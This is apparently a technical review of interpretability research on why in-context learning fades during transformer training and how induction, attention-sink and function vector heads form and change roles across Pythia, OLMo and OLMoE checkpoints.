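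Special test sequences distinguish in-context learning from in-weights learning. In the in-context test, two characters appear four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so memorised labels do not help and guessing between the two gives 50% accuracy. The in-weights test keeps the labels from training but leaves the query's character out of the sequence, so the network cannot copy its label from the context.

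### In-context learning appears and then fades

The main experiment used a 12-layer transformer and 1,600 characters with 20 images each. In-context learning appeared and then disappeared, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly rose. The training loss fell throughout.

The runs lasted up to 50 million steps of 32 sequences each. A 2022 study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. The ability looked permanent at that point, and nothing in the loss suggested that it would fade.

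The extra training mattered because it gave the network many more chances to memorise. Exact sequences almost never recurred, since about 10²⁷ were possible, but the same 32,000 images kept recurring. By the end of the longest runs, each image had been the query about 50,000 times, compared with 500 times when the earlier study stopped.

Some tests also detect the change sooner than others. In side experiments with 12,800 characters, Singh and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels of two characters, so that copying and memory gave opposite answers. This test showed in-context learning declining before the test with labels 0 and 1 did.

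Adding layers did not prevent in-context learning from fading. Using more characters slowed the fading, as did a moderately skewed distribution in which a few characters were common and many were rare. The researchers also replaced the images with token vectors from the LLaMA language models. In-context learning was harder to obtain with these data and did not appear from every random starting point, but whenever it appeared, it later faded.

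The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. As the researchers strengthened the penalty, in-context learning faded more slowly, until it no longer faded within the run. Accuracy on the in-weights test then began to fade instead. They infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorisation does. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning faded again, and the network did not learn to answer from its weights either.

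Penalising only the feed-forward layers, or only the image-processing network, also reduced the fading, but penalising only the attention layers did not. Earlier work had found that feed-forward layers store much of what a model memorises, so this suggests that memorisation was displacing in-context learning. Making the model's vectors longer also slowed the fading. On data that allowed only one strategy, longer vectors consistently helped memorisation but not in-context learning, so the slower fading probably came from less competition for space in the residual stream.

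### What takes its place

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading in a network small enough to analyse in detail. It had the same two-layer, attention-only design as the 2024 network. They used 12,800 characters, and each sequence had only two image-label pairs before the query.

They used four kinds of test. In the examples below, letters stand for characters, and training has always paired X with 24, Y with 25 and Z with 26.

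| Test | Example sequence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | X 0 Y 1 X | Whether the network can copy the label paired with X in the sequence |
| In-weights | Y 25 Z 26 X | Whether it can produce 24 from memory alone |
| Mixed | Y 24 Z 26 X | Whether it can pick out 24 when 24 is present but next to the wrong image |
| Flip | X 25 Y 24 X | Whether it follows the sequence (25) or its memory (24) |

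The network hardly learned to answer from memory alone. Even in a run 16 times as long as the main one, its accuracy on the in-weights test was 0.08%, where chance was about 0.008%. But it did very well on the mixed test. It had learned which label belonged to the query, and it found that label in the sequence and copied it, regardless of the image beside it. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the answers on the flip test gradually shifted from the sequence to memory.

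During the in-context phase, the network used an ordinary induction circuit, in which first-layer heads attended from each label to the image before it. Later, these heads attended from each label to itself instead. The second-layer heads still matched the query to a label's position and copied the label, but the match now depended on the memorised pairing. The researchers suspect that the first layer had learned to turn each label into a typical representation of its character, though they could not verify this directly.

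To locate the change, they exchanged weights between checkpoints. When they gave every checkpoint the second layer and readout from the end of training, the network's behaviour after the initial plateau was nearly the same as in the original run, including the rise and fall of in-context learning. When they instead fixed the first layer and input embedding at their values from one checkpoint, behaviour stopped changing from that point on. The switch between strategies therefore happened in the first layer.

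The second-layer heads were induction heads at first and later became part of a different strategy, though their own computation changed little. This complicates the idea that a head has a role of its own, because the same head can do a different job when its inputs change.

### How the two strategies help and hinder each other

If the network ends up using memory, it is puzzling that in-context learning appears at all. Singh and colleagues (2025) trained the same network on sequences with random labels, where only in-context learning works, and it stayed on a long plateau. In-context learning had formed much faster on the original data, even though it was optional there.

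The shared second layer explains this. When the researchers supplied the second layer and readout from the end of the original run, the network quickly developed in-context learning on the random labels. But the original run's in-context phase might have shaped those weights, so they repeated the experiment with weights from a network trained only on sequences like those in the mixed test, where copying the label next to a matching image is impossible. Weights taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still made in-context learning possible, but earlier and later ones did not.

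The strategies compete in the first layer, because more attention to the label itself leaves less for the image before it. When Singh and colleagues moved the network trained on the mixed task to the original data, early checkpoints developed in-context learning for a while, but later ones never did. They call this combination of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

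Experiments ruled out two other explanations. In-context learning is not a necessary step towards the final strategy, which developed at about the usual time even when the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token. In-context learning also does not depend on a few heads that happen to start close to the right weights. When the researchers disabled the three first-layer heads that had supported it from the start of a new run, in-context learning emerged only slightly later.

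The paper also extends the earlier product model of the induction circuit. With single numbers in place of the vectors it uses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left[(1-abc)^2+\mu\right](1-dbc)^2+\kappa a^2d^2$$

Here $a$ stands for attention to the previous token, $d$ for attention to the label itself, and $b$ and $c$ for the shared parts in the second layer. The last term raises the loss when the model has both $a$ and $d$, and $\mu$ is the disadvantage of in-context learning. When $b$ and $c$ are 1, the loss is $\mu$ if $a$ is 1 and $d$ is 0, and zero if $a$ is 0 and $d$ is 1.

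When in-context learning has formed and $d$ is still 0, the gradient pushes $d$ up at a rate of $2\mu$. As $d$ grows, the last term pushes $a$ back down. In-context learning still comes first if $d$ develops more slowly, which the researchers arranged by making its vector eight times as long. When they set $\mu$ to zero, in-context learning formed and stayed.

This suggested making the task easier for in-context learning. The matching image in the sequence was normally a different drawing of the query's character. When both were exactly the same drawing, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer model with feed-forward layers, but there it had not fully faded on the original task by the end of the run, so the comparison is less conclusive.

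The replacement may also be temporary. In a two-layer network with feed-forward layers and only five images per character, in-context learning faded and later returned.

### The balance of simplicity and fit

Other researchers explain the switch without referring to particular heads. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of inputs $x$ and noisy outputs $y = t \cdot x$, where $t$ is a hidden vector. Each sequence used one vector from a fixed set. A network can estimate $t$ from the examples alone, which works for any vector. It can also learn the set and work out which member fits the examples. This gives better predictions on the training data but fails on new vectors.

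With a set of intermediate size, the networks first behaved like the general method and later specialised. Carroll and colleagues propose that a network trades accuracy against complexity, and that the balance shifts during training. Under this account, a simple solution comes first, and a more complex one replaces it once there is enough evidence that it fits better. To test this, they estimated complexity with the local learning coefficient, which Wang and colleagues adapted to single heads.

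They also describe an alternative explanation that doesn't require a preference for simplicity. At first, a network has seen too few examples of a rare class to answer accurately from memory, so copying from the sequence works better. As examples accumulate, memory becomes more accurate than copying, because copying depends on an imperfect match.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into a formula. Their account is rational in the sense used in cognitive science: it explains a learner's behaviour as the best response to its data, given its limitations. It treats the network as a mixture of a memorising solution $M$ and a general solution $G$. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favour of the memorising solution are

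$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\left(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising solution's loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the solutions' estimated complexities, based on how small ordinary compression software can make the code and data needed to carry them out. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

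For example, if we use made-up values of 0.5 for $\alpha$, 0.1 for $\gamma\Delta L$ and 20 for the complexity term, then $\eta = 0.1\sqrt{N}-20$, and the switch comes at 40,000 steps. Halving $\Delta L$ delays the switch to 160,000 steps. More training tasks make memorising more complex and reduce its advantage, so the time to the switch should grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. If the advantage becomes small enough, the general solution could last indefinitely.

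Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on linear regression, classification and predicting draws from urns. In each case they fitted the three constants to checkpoints from 11 training runs. The predicted mixture correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with how close the networks' outputs were to each solution. The time to the switch also grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, though the last two measured switches deviated from the prediction.

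The formula is good at predicting when behaviour changes, but it doesn't predict which components change. It also treats the two solutions as separate, so it can't explain why in-context learning formed faster in the image task when memorisation was possible too. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that compression is only a rough measure of how hard a solution is for a transformer.

### Stable environments and the cost of learning

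*An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares the two strategies to two forms of biological adaptation. A water flea grows a protective helmet when it detects chemicals from predators, much as a network adjusts its answer to the prompt. If conditions remain stable over many generations, evolution can make permanent a trait that at first needed a trigger. If the analogy holds, stable tasks should favour relying on memory, while changing tasks should favour using the prompt, provided its examples are reliable.

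Ku and colleagues tested this in four-layer transformers by varying how often the right answers changed during training and how often the examples in the prompt were correct. The predictions largely held. On the handwritten characters, however, networks trained with prompt examples that were always correct kept using them even when the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that memorising the labels may have been too hard to learn. The runs may also have been too short, at 50,000 steps of 128 sequences. That is 6.4 million sequences, fewer than half as many as in the 2022 study that did not detect the fading.

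To explain which strategy comes first, Ku and colleagues added up the loss over a whole training run in conditions that favoured only one strategy. A lower total means the strategy is easier to learn. For the characters, in-context learning was easier and usually came first. When the task was to predict points on a sine wave, memory was easier. In a moderately stable environment, it came first and in-context learning later replaced it.

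Part of the sine-wave result may come from how the experiment controlled stability. In the moderately stable environment, the wave's height and position at each step were 80% of their previous values plus 20% of a new random draw. This made them vary only a third as much as they did with a new draw every time. A network could therefore do fairly well by memorising an average wave, without tracking the current one.

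More direct evidence comes from varying how hard the characters are to memorise. With 1,623 characters, the network began using the prompt early in training. With 100, which are much easier to memorise, it first relied on memory and later switched to the prompt. In this experiment each label changed about once every 2,000 steps on average, so memorised answers kept going out of date. The learning rate also fell during the run, which would have made those answers harder to update and may have contributed to the switch.

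### When induction comes late or never forms

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes models that usually learn in context first, then gradually switch to memory. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which memory came first and slowed the induction head's formation. The network had two layers with one head each and learned to complete pairs of tokens. Each common token usually had the same partner, so the network could memorise many of the answers. Each rare token appeared in only one sequence, so the network had to look up its partner there.

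Memorising needed only one part to develop, compared with three for induction. Once the network had memorised the usual partners, the sequences it could answer this way no longer pushed it towards induction. The gradient towards induction shrank to a fraction

$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

of its original size, where $f_r$ is the share of queries with a rare token and $f_v$ is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If these are 0.1 and 0.2, the fraction is 0.28. If both are zero, almost no gradient remains. Repeating the relevant pair has the opposite effect: in a long context, two copies roughly double the gradient.

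These results depend on simplifying assumptions, including fixed value and output matrices. But they identify a condition for the two strategies to coexist, because memory can't supply the partner of a new token.

Sometimes memorisation prevents induction from appearing at all. In the image task, in-context learning did not emerge with 1,600 characters and only five images of each, or when a few characters made up most of the data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found numerical thresholds for a similar effect. They trained two-layer transformers with feed-forward layers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

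With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks learned to recognise the chain and recall its transition probabilities, and no induction head formed. With more chains, an induction head formed first and estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting point. Slowing the growth of previous-state attention raised the threshold about twofold, and giving the network the identity of the chain, which made memorising easier, raised it about tenfold. Both results are what one would expect if the outcome depended on which strategy developed faster.

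With between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the induction head was temporary. The time until memorisation overtook it grew roughly as $1/(7{,}000-K)^2$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so the induction head was overtaken about four times later with 4,000 chains than with 1,000. Above 7,000 chains the induction head should last, although this threshold is extrapolated from shorter runs.

The first layer continued to attend to the previous state after the switch. The second layer stopped searching for matches and began averaging over the whole sequence to identify the chain. In the image task, the first layer changed and the second stayed much the same. The component that changes therefore depends on what the new strategy can reuse, and a model can lose a behaviour even when training has overwritten only part of the circuit.

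### Why language models may keep induction

These experiments show that a transformer can lose an ability while its training loss improves, but they do not show that large language models lose induction. In the image task, each image always has the same answer, and the network sees it many thousands of times. Once the network has memorised the answers, copying from the sequence adds little. Ordinary text keeps introducing names and phrases that the model has not memorised, and familiar words are often followed by different text in different documents. According to Musat and colleagues' analysis, these conditions maintain the pressure to learn induction.

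A repeated word in a text also usually has the same tokens each time, whereas two drawings of the same character differ. In this respect, text is closer to the version of the image task in which in-context learning persisted. This comparison is only suggestive, because a token's internal representation also depends on the words around it.

Singh and colleagues (2023) say that perhaps their most significant limitation is that they did not test large language models. Their experiment with LLaMA token vectors kept the artificial labels, so it did not test induction in text. In the public models that researchers have followed through training, induction persists, although some of the heads that perform it change. A model might still come to rely on memory instead of induction for phrases that are very common in its training data, and a test on random tokens would not detect this.

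## Public checkpoints: the function stays while the heads change

Two studies show how public language models keep an ability while the heads that implement it change. Tigges and colleagues followed the circuits for four simple tasks in the Pythia models, and Xu followed induction heads in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE.

### Circuits for four tasks

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn and that other researchers had already studied in finished models.

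| Task | Example prompt | Correct continuation | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" rather than "John" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" rather than "she" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number from 33 to 99 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" rather than "is" | 200 |

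For the first two tasks, they measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong words. The other two tasks have several right and wrong answers, so for those they used the difference in total probability.

Each prompt has a corrupted version that changes the correct answer or makes it less clear. In the war prompt, the corrupted start year ends in 01, which makes early years acceptable. The researchers used these pairs to look for the smallest circuit that preserved 80% of the model's performance. For example, if the full model's logit difference in favour of "Mary" is 3, the circuit's must be at least 2.4. A circuit can therefore leave out components responsible for the last fifth of the performance, and a component close to the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit without changing much.

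They repeated this at the 154 checkpoints of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the two largest Pythia models they measured only performance, because finding circuits would have taken too much compute.

All the models except the smallest ended training with about the same performance on each task. Once a model had started to learn a task, its performance rarely fell by much. Larger models did not always learn faster. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned at about the same speed as the 160-million-parameter model.

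The relevant heads appeared at about the same time as the abilities. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Successor heads, which raise the logit of "12" after "11" or "Friday" after "Thursday", emerged around the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the indirect-object task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as performance on that task rose or just before.

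Later in training, the successor heads as a group scored lower on the test for their role, but the models did no worse on the greater-than task. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been performing the role, each with a larger effect on the output.

### How the indirect-object circuit works

To find out whether such changes alter the procedure itself, the researchers first worked out the three steps that the fully trained Pythia-160M uses for the indirect-object task. They followed an earlier analysis of GPT-2.

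The model first has to detect that "John" occurs twice. Induction heads provide this information in Pythia-160M. Larger Pythia models also use duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence.

S-inhibition heads then act on the name-mover heads. The S stands for the subject of the sentence, here "John". The output of the S-inhibition heads carries the subject's name and position, which makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

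In the last step, the name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Copy suppression heads help by lowering the logit of "John", without using the output of the S-inhibition heads. In GPT-2, copy suppression heads make the answer worse by lowering the logit of the correct name. In Pythia, both names already have high logits by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the logit of the name that the prompt repeats.

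### Heads change places in Pythia-160M

Tigges and colleagues then tracked up to five of the strongest heads of each type in Pythia-160M. They label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, so (4,6) is head 6 in layer 4, counting from zero.

Head (4,6) became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The main successor head, (5,9), lost its role towards the end of training, just as (11,0) became a stronger successor head. A study of the finished model would identify (11,0) but would not show (5,9)'s earlier role.

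The test for name-mover heads measures whether a head would copy a name if it attended perfectly to that name. It takes the vector for the name after the first feed-forward layer, applies the head's value and output matrices and then the readout, and checks whether the name's logit is among the five highest. So when head (4,6) fails the test, it can no longer copy names, even if it still attends to them.

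It is unclear how the model adjusts when a head stops performing its role. Tigges and colleagues mention self-repair, in which other components make up for the loss of one, but they did not test it. Redundancy could also preserve the function. If a language model has spare name-mover heads, as Singh and colleagues' small network had spare induction heads, no particular head has to keep its role.

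### Testing whether the procedure changed

For each of the three steps, the researchers calculated what share of the effect came from heads of the expected type. In simplified form, the score for a step is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{expected type}} |e_h|}{\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{all heads}} |e_h|}$$

Here $e_h$ is the effect of head $h$ on the difference between the two names' logits through one route in the model. The researchers measured it with path patching, a version of patching that isolates that route. To test the second step, they replaced one S-inhibition head's output with its output from an altered prompt, let only the name-mover heads respond to the change, and recorded how far the final logit difference moved. If the S-inhibition heads moved it by a total of 1.2 and all heads together by 2.0, the score would be 60%.

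The heads of each type were chosen again at every checkpoint, so the score stays the same if one name-mover head replaces another of equal strength. It falls if heads outside the description take over part of the computation.

They ran the test on Pythia-160M at every checkpoint after all the types of head had appeared in the circuit, and on the larger models at about a third of those checkpoints. The scores were stable throughout, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not change sharply when individual heads changed.

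This is good evidence that the described part of the procedure lasted, but a score of 60% means that heads outside the description produce 40% of the effect, and what they do could have changed. Some of the criteria were also loose. For example, a head counted towards the first step if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average. The test also starts only once the circuit is complete, so it can't show whether the model used a different method before that.

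The same description fitted the larger models well, except for the duplicate-token heads. All the Pythia models have closely related architectures and learned from the same text in the same order, which makes this similarity less surprising.

### How much of a circuit is replaced

The researchers also used Jaccard overlap to compare all the heads and feed-forward layers in each checkpoint's circuit with those in earlier checkpoints' circuits, giving more weight to recent checkpoints. Circuits were generally more stable in larger models than in those with 70 and 160 million parameters. The circuit for gendered pronouns sometimes changed considerably even late in training.

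When the researchers compared each circuit with the final one instead, components entered and left the circuit at every checkpoint, but the overlap tended to rise, so the circuits moved gradually towards their final form rather than reaching it early. Some of the short-term changes may come from the 80% threshold, since marginally important components can cross it in either direction. Consistent with this, the overlap changed more smoothly when the researchers compared connections weighted by importance.

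Larger models also used larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of circuit components ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. In the larger models, more heads shared a role, so the work was not divided more finely.

These results are for tasks that a small model can do well, and there may be few ways to do them. A harder task could allow several procedures, and a model might switch between them as it learns. Tigges and colleagues tested the procedure's stability only on the indirect-object task in Pythia models. The pronoun and agreement tasks depend mostly on feed-forward layers, whose functions are harder to classify.

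### Induction heads come and go in three larger models

Xu's study adds two models from outside the Pythia family and much longer training runs. Xu applies the attention screen for induction heads, with its threshold of 50, to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at up to ten checkpoints each.

Induction heads appeared early in every model. At least two-thirds of the final heads in Pythia and OLMo, and a similar share in OLMoE, had passed the screen within the first 0.3–2% of training. But so had several heads that later failed it. Xu's overlaps, together with the heads named in the paper, fit the following counts:

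| Model | In both the first and final sets | Dropped out | Joined later | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

The exact overlap depends on the threshold, but it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100.

Some of the heads that dropped out had been among the strongest. In OLMoE, the two leading heads at the first checkpoint, (7,15) and (6,1), attended to the correct token about 165 and 156 times as much as to other positions. By the end of training these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1, while the ratio for (9,8) had risen from 25 to 165. In Pythia, (4,4) and (5,7) began about equally strong, but only (4,4) stayed strong. Head (7,0) was absent at first and ended with a ratio of 113.

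The changes in OLMo are less striking. One of its late heads, (12,8), passed the screen only at the final checkpoint, where it ended at 56, just above the threshold. Xu had no measurement between 1,350 and 3,048 billion tokens. According to AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), OLMo was trained in stages, and the last stage used higher-quality text and a learning rate that fell to zero. This last stage may have strengthened the head, in which case its late arrival is weak evidence of what further ordinary training would have done.

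The overlaps that Tigges and colleagues report are not directly comparable with Xu's. They counted a component as part of a circuit if its connections helped produce the answer, whereas Xu counted heads that showed one attention pattern. A head can lose that pattern and still help produce the answer.

### What happened to the heads that dropped out

Xu tested this with ablation, again using random heads from the same layers as a control. The test used the same sequences as the screen, and the model was correct if it gave B the highest probability after the second A.

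Some of the heads that stopped attending to B became attention sinks, fixed on the first token. The others became duplicate-token heads, which in this test attend from the second A to the first A. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Soon after formation | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three heads that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | not reported | −3.8 |
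| OLMoE: all heads that dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: (6,1), which became a duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: (10,2), which became a sink | not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| OLMoE: (3,15), always a duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.2 |

Induction depended heavily on Pythia's three early heads when they formed, but not at all by the end of training. In OLMoE, head (10,2) also had no clear effect at the end, while (6,1) still mattered. Because both heads are in the same model, Xu concludes that a head's eventual role, rather than the type of model, determines whether induction still depends on it. The comparison covers very few heads. OLMoE's other head of the second kind, (7,15), was part of the group ablation, but Xu reports no separate result for it.

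The low accuracy on this test makes the final figures harder to interpret. By the end of training, the models predicted B correctly only about 4–5% of the time. Removing (3,15) lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, eliminating well over half of the correct answers. But an unlucky choice of random heads could also change accuracy by several points, so Xu drew between four and eight random sets for each comparison. The sets compared with (3,15) reduced accuracy by 0.48 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48, so the head's effect was 5.6 standard deviations from that average.

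The losses in OLMoE also add up to more than the model's total accuracy, which was only 4 or 5 points. Removing head (6,1) lowers accuracy by 3.1 points, removing (3,15) lowers it by 3.2, and removing the later heads lowers it by 4.3. Many of the correct answers must therefore depend on several of these heads at once, as one would expect if the heads carry out successive steps of the same computation.

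Removing heads soon after they formed lowered accuracy by about 10 points in both Pythia and OLMoE, so both models must have been correct at least 10% of the time at that stage. Their accuracy on this test had therefore fallen by half or more by the end of training. These results support the claim that the models could still perform induction, but not Xu's stronger claim that induction was stable throughout training.

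The fall may not mean they became worse at copying in ordinary text. In the test, a single token recurs after many random ones, which is weak evidence that the next token will also repeat. A well-trained model may need a longer match before it predicts a repetition. Tigges and colleagues' performance measurements are better evidence that abilities last, since their models rarely became worse at the four tasks.

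### Why the attention screen misses some of the heads

The screen selects heads that attend from the second A to B. A duplicate-token head attends to the first A, one position before B, so it fails the screen however much it contributes to induction. Head (3,15) in OLMoE is the clearest case. It did not attend to B more than to other positions at any checkpoint, yet removing it harmed induction about as much as removing head (6,1).

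Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier A is one step of induction. A later head could then attend to the position right after it and copy B. This differs from the standard account, which relies on a previous-token head, but it matches the alternative that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2. If OLMoE uses that method too, (6,1) has moved from the last step of the circuit to an earlier one.

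The ablations are consistent with this, but they can't show where the information from (6,1) goes. Path patching, which Tigges and colleagues used, could test whether the final induction heads read that information. If they do, two of the three heads that seem to have left OLMoE's induction circuit had only changed roles within it, and the overlap of 0.29 makes the turnover look larger than it was. In Pythia, by contrast, all three heads had stopped contributing to the task, so the screen and the ablation agree.

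Induction heads became duplicate-token heads in only one of the three models, OLMoE. One example is not enough to tell whether the cause is OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design, its training data, or chance.

Chance affects which heads take part. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) identified a separate circuit for each of six versions of a 51-million-parameter model trained from different random starting points. There is only one run of each of the three larger models. Turnover is probably common, since it occurs in two of them and OLMo has at least late growth, but another run of the same model would probably involve different heads and might have a different amount of turnover.

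It is also uncertain how far the results apply to ordinary text. Xu found that the circuit identified on random tokens also performed induction on natural text in the finished OLMoE, but did not test this at earlier checkpoints or for the heads that had dropped out.

### Attention sinks accumulate

Attention sinks develop differently from induction heads. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token can serve as a default. Between the first checkpoint with sinks and the final checkpoint, the number of sink heads rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Xu found no head that became a sink and later stopped being one, at any threshold.

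However, Xu dates OLMo's first sink to 10 billion tokens and also reports that the model had none at 23 or 52 billion. Either one head reverted or one of these figures is wrong. The general pattern is still clear because the later counts rise steeply.

The sets of heads in other classes did change, especially in OLMoE. The number of OLMoE heads that mainly attended to their own position rose from 37 to 44, as 22 heads left the class and 29 joined it. In the other two models, fewer than ten heads left any of these classes.

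Sinks took much longer than induction heads to spread through the models. The table shows the first measured checkpoint, in billions of training tokens, at which each model had at least three induction heads or a given share of sinks.

| Model | Three induction heads | 10% of heads are sinks | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 6 | 300 | not reached |
| OLMo 1B | 23 | 264 | 264 | 264 |
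| OLMoE | 20 | 41 | 419 | 1,677 |

OLMo took about 11 times as many tokens to reach the point where half of its heads were sinks as it took to form three induction heads. In OLMoE, the ratio was 21. Xu concludes that the formation of induction heads and the spread of sinks are separate events, at least in these two models.

How much later sinks appear than induction depends heavily on the milestone used. In OLMoE, sinks made up 10% of heads after twice as many tokens as induction needed, and 70% after 84 times as many. A few sinks were already present at its first public checkpoint, along with the induction heads. The evidence therefore shows that sinks spread much later, but not that the first ones form later. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show which came first.

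Sinks also spread from the middle of the network. In OLMo, layers 3 to 5 were the first to contain many sinks, and layer 2 followed. In OLMoE, layer 2 had no sinks until about halfway through training. None of the models had a sink in its first two layers, and Pythia had none in its first four. Xu suggests that a sink becomes useful only after earlier layers have combined information from several tokens, but does not test this.

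A head classed as a sink in this study may also be active in ordinary text. Xu measured attention at one position in sequences of random tokens, which would not activate a head that specialises in, say, computer code or names. Such a head might attend to the first token instead. The ablations show that Pythia's three former induction heads no longer help with this test, but they may now have other functions.

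### What the model cards change

Xu also compares the three models to separate the effects of data and architecture. The share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens in OLMo, but rose gradually in OLMoE. Xu says both models were trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, and therefore attributes the difference to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design.

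The developers' documents contradict this. AI2's card for OLMo 1B lists its training data as version 1.7 of Dolma, but OLMoE was trained on a mixture of DCLM text and parts of Dolma, according to both *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) and AI2's model card, *OLMoE 1B 7B 0924* (2024). The two datasets overlap, but in a controlled comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, models trained on the mixture did clearly better on three benchmarks than models trained on Dolma 1.7.

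The architectures also differ in more than the use of experts. OLMoE, unlike OLMo, normalises its queries and keys before comparing them. This changes how a head computes attention, so it could plausibly affect sinks directly. The developers also drew the initial weights differently.

Xu's other comparison, between Pythia and OLMo, has a similar problem. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B* card confirms Xu's statement that the model was trained on the Pile. But OLMo also has a different transformer design, twice as many heads per layer and about ten times as much training, so the difference in their sinks can't be attributed to the data alone.

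None of this affects the results within each model, such as the turnover of induction heads or the order in which sinks spread through the layers. To isolate the effect of experts, researchers would need two models that differ only in whether they use experts. Muennighoff and colleagues trained such a pair for 130 billion tokens. That run is probably too short to show a jump as late as OLMo's, but long enough to compare with the gradual rise in OLMoE, where 42% of heads were sinks by 104 billion tokens.

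## Public checkpoints: heads that take on a different role

The three Pythia 1B induction heads that Xu saw turn into attention sinks no longer contributed to induction by the end of training. Other heads appear to move from one useful role to another. The main case is function vector heads, whose output summarises the task shown by the examples in a prompt. In the Pythia models, many of these heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

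### Finding function vector heads

In the few-shot prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the task is to give the opposite of a word, so the right answer is "slow". A function vector head carries a summary of the task that stays much the same whichever words the prompt uses.

Yin and Steinhardt looked for such heads in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. For each head $a$ and task $t$, they averaged the head's output over many correct prompts to get $\bar{a}^t$. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples ("hot: small, big: cold"), so that the prompt no longer showed the task. The function vector score is the gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$ when the average replaces the head's own output:

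$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f$ gives the model's probabilities. If the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 37 tasks and counted the 2% of heads with the highest averages as function vector heads, and the 2% with the highest induction scores as induction heads.

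One test of whether these heads encode the task was to sum the average outputs of the top 2% and insert the result a third of the way through the network. On shuffled prompts, this restored most of the accuracy the models had with correct examples, except in Pythia 2.8B. Function vector scores were very low in Pythia 70M and Llama 2.

Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly separate. The two groups did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by only 5–15% in the others. But in most models, function vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Because of this correlation, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads when they removed induction heads. Without that precaution, the two ablations did increasingly similar damage as they removed more heads, probably because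 the two lists overlapped more.

They also ran the reverse ablation, removing function vector heads but keeping the top 2% of induction heads. Few-shot accuracy dropped sharply, and the gap between the two ablations widened with model size. For these tests they identified function vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so they did not choose the heads for their effect on the test tasks.

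### From induction to function vectors

Yin and Steinhardt measured heads' induction and function vector scores at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. The strongest induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after which their average score levelled off or declined slightly. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. With only eight checkpoints, these timings are approximate.

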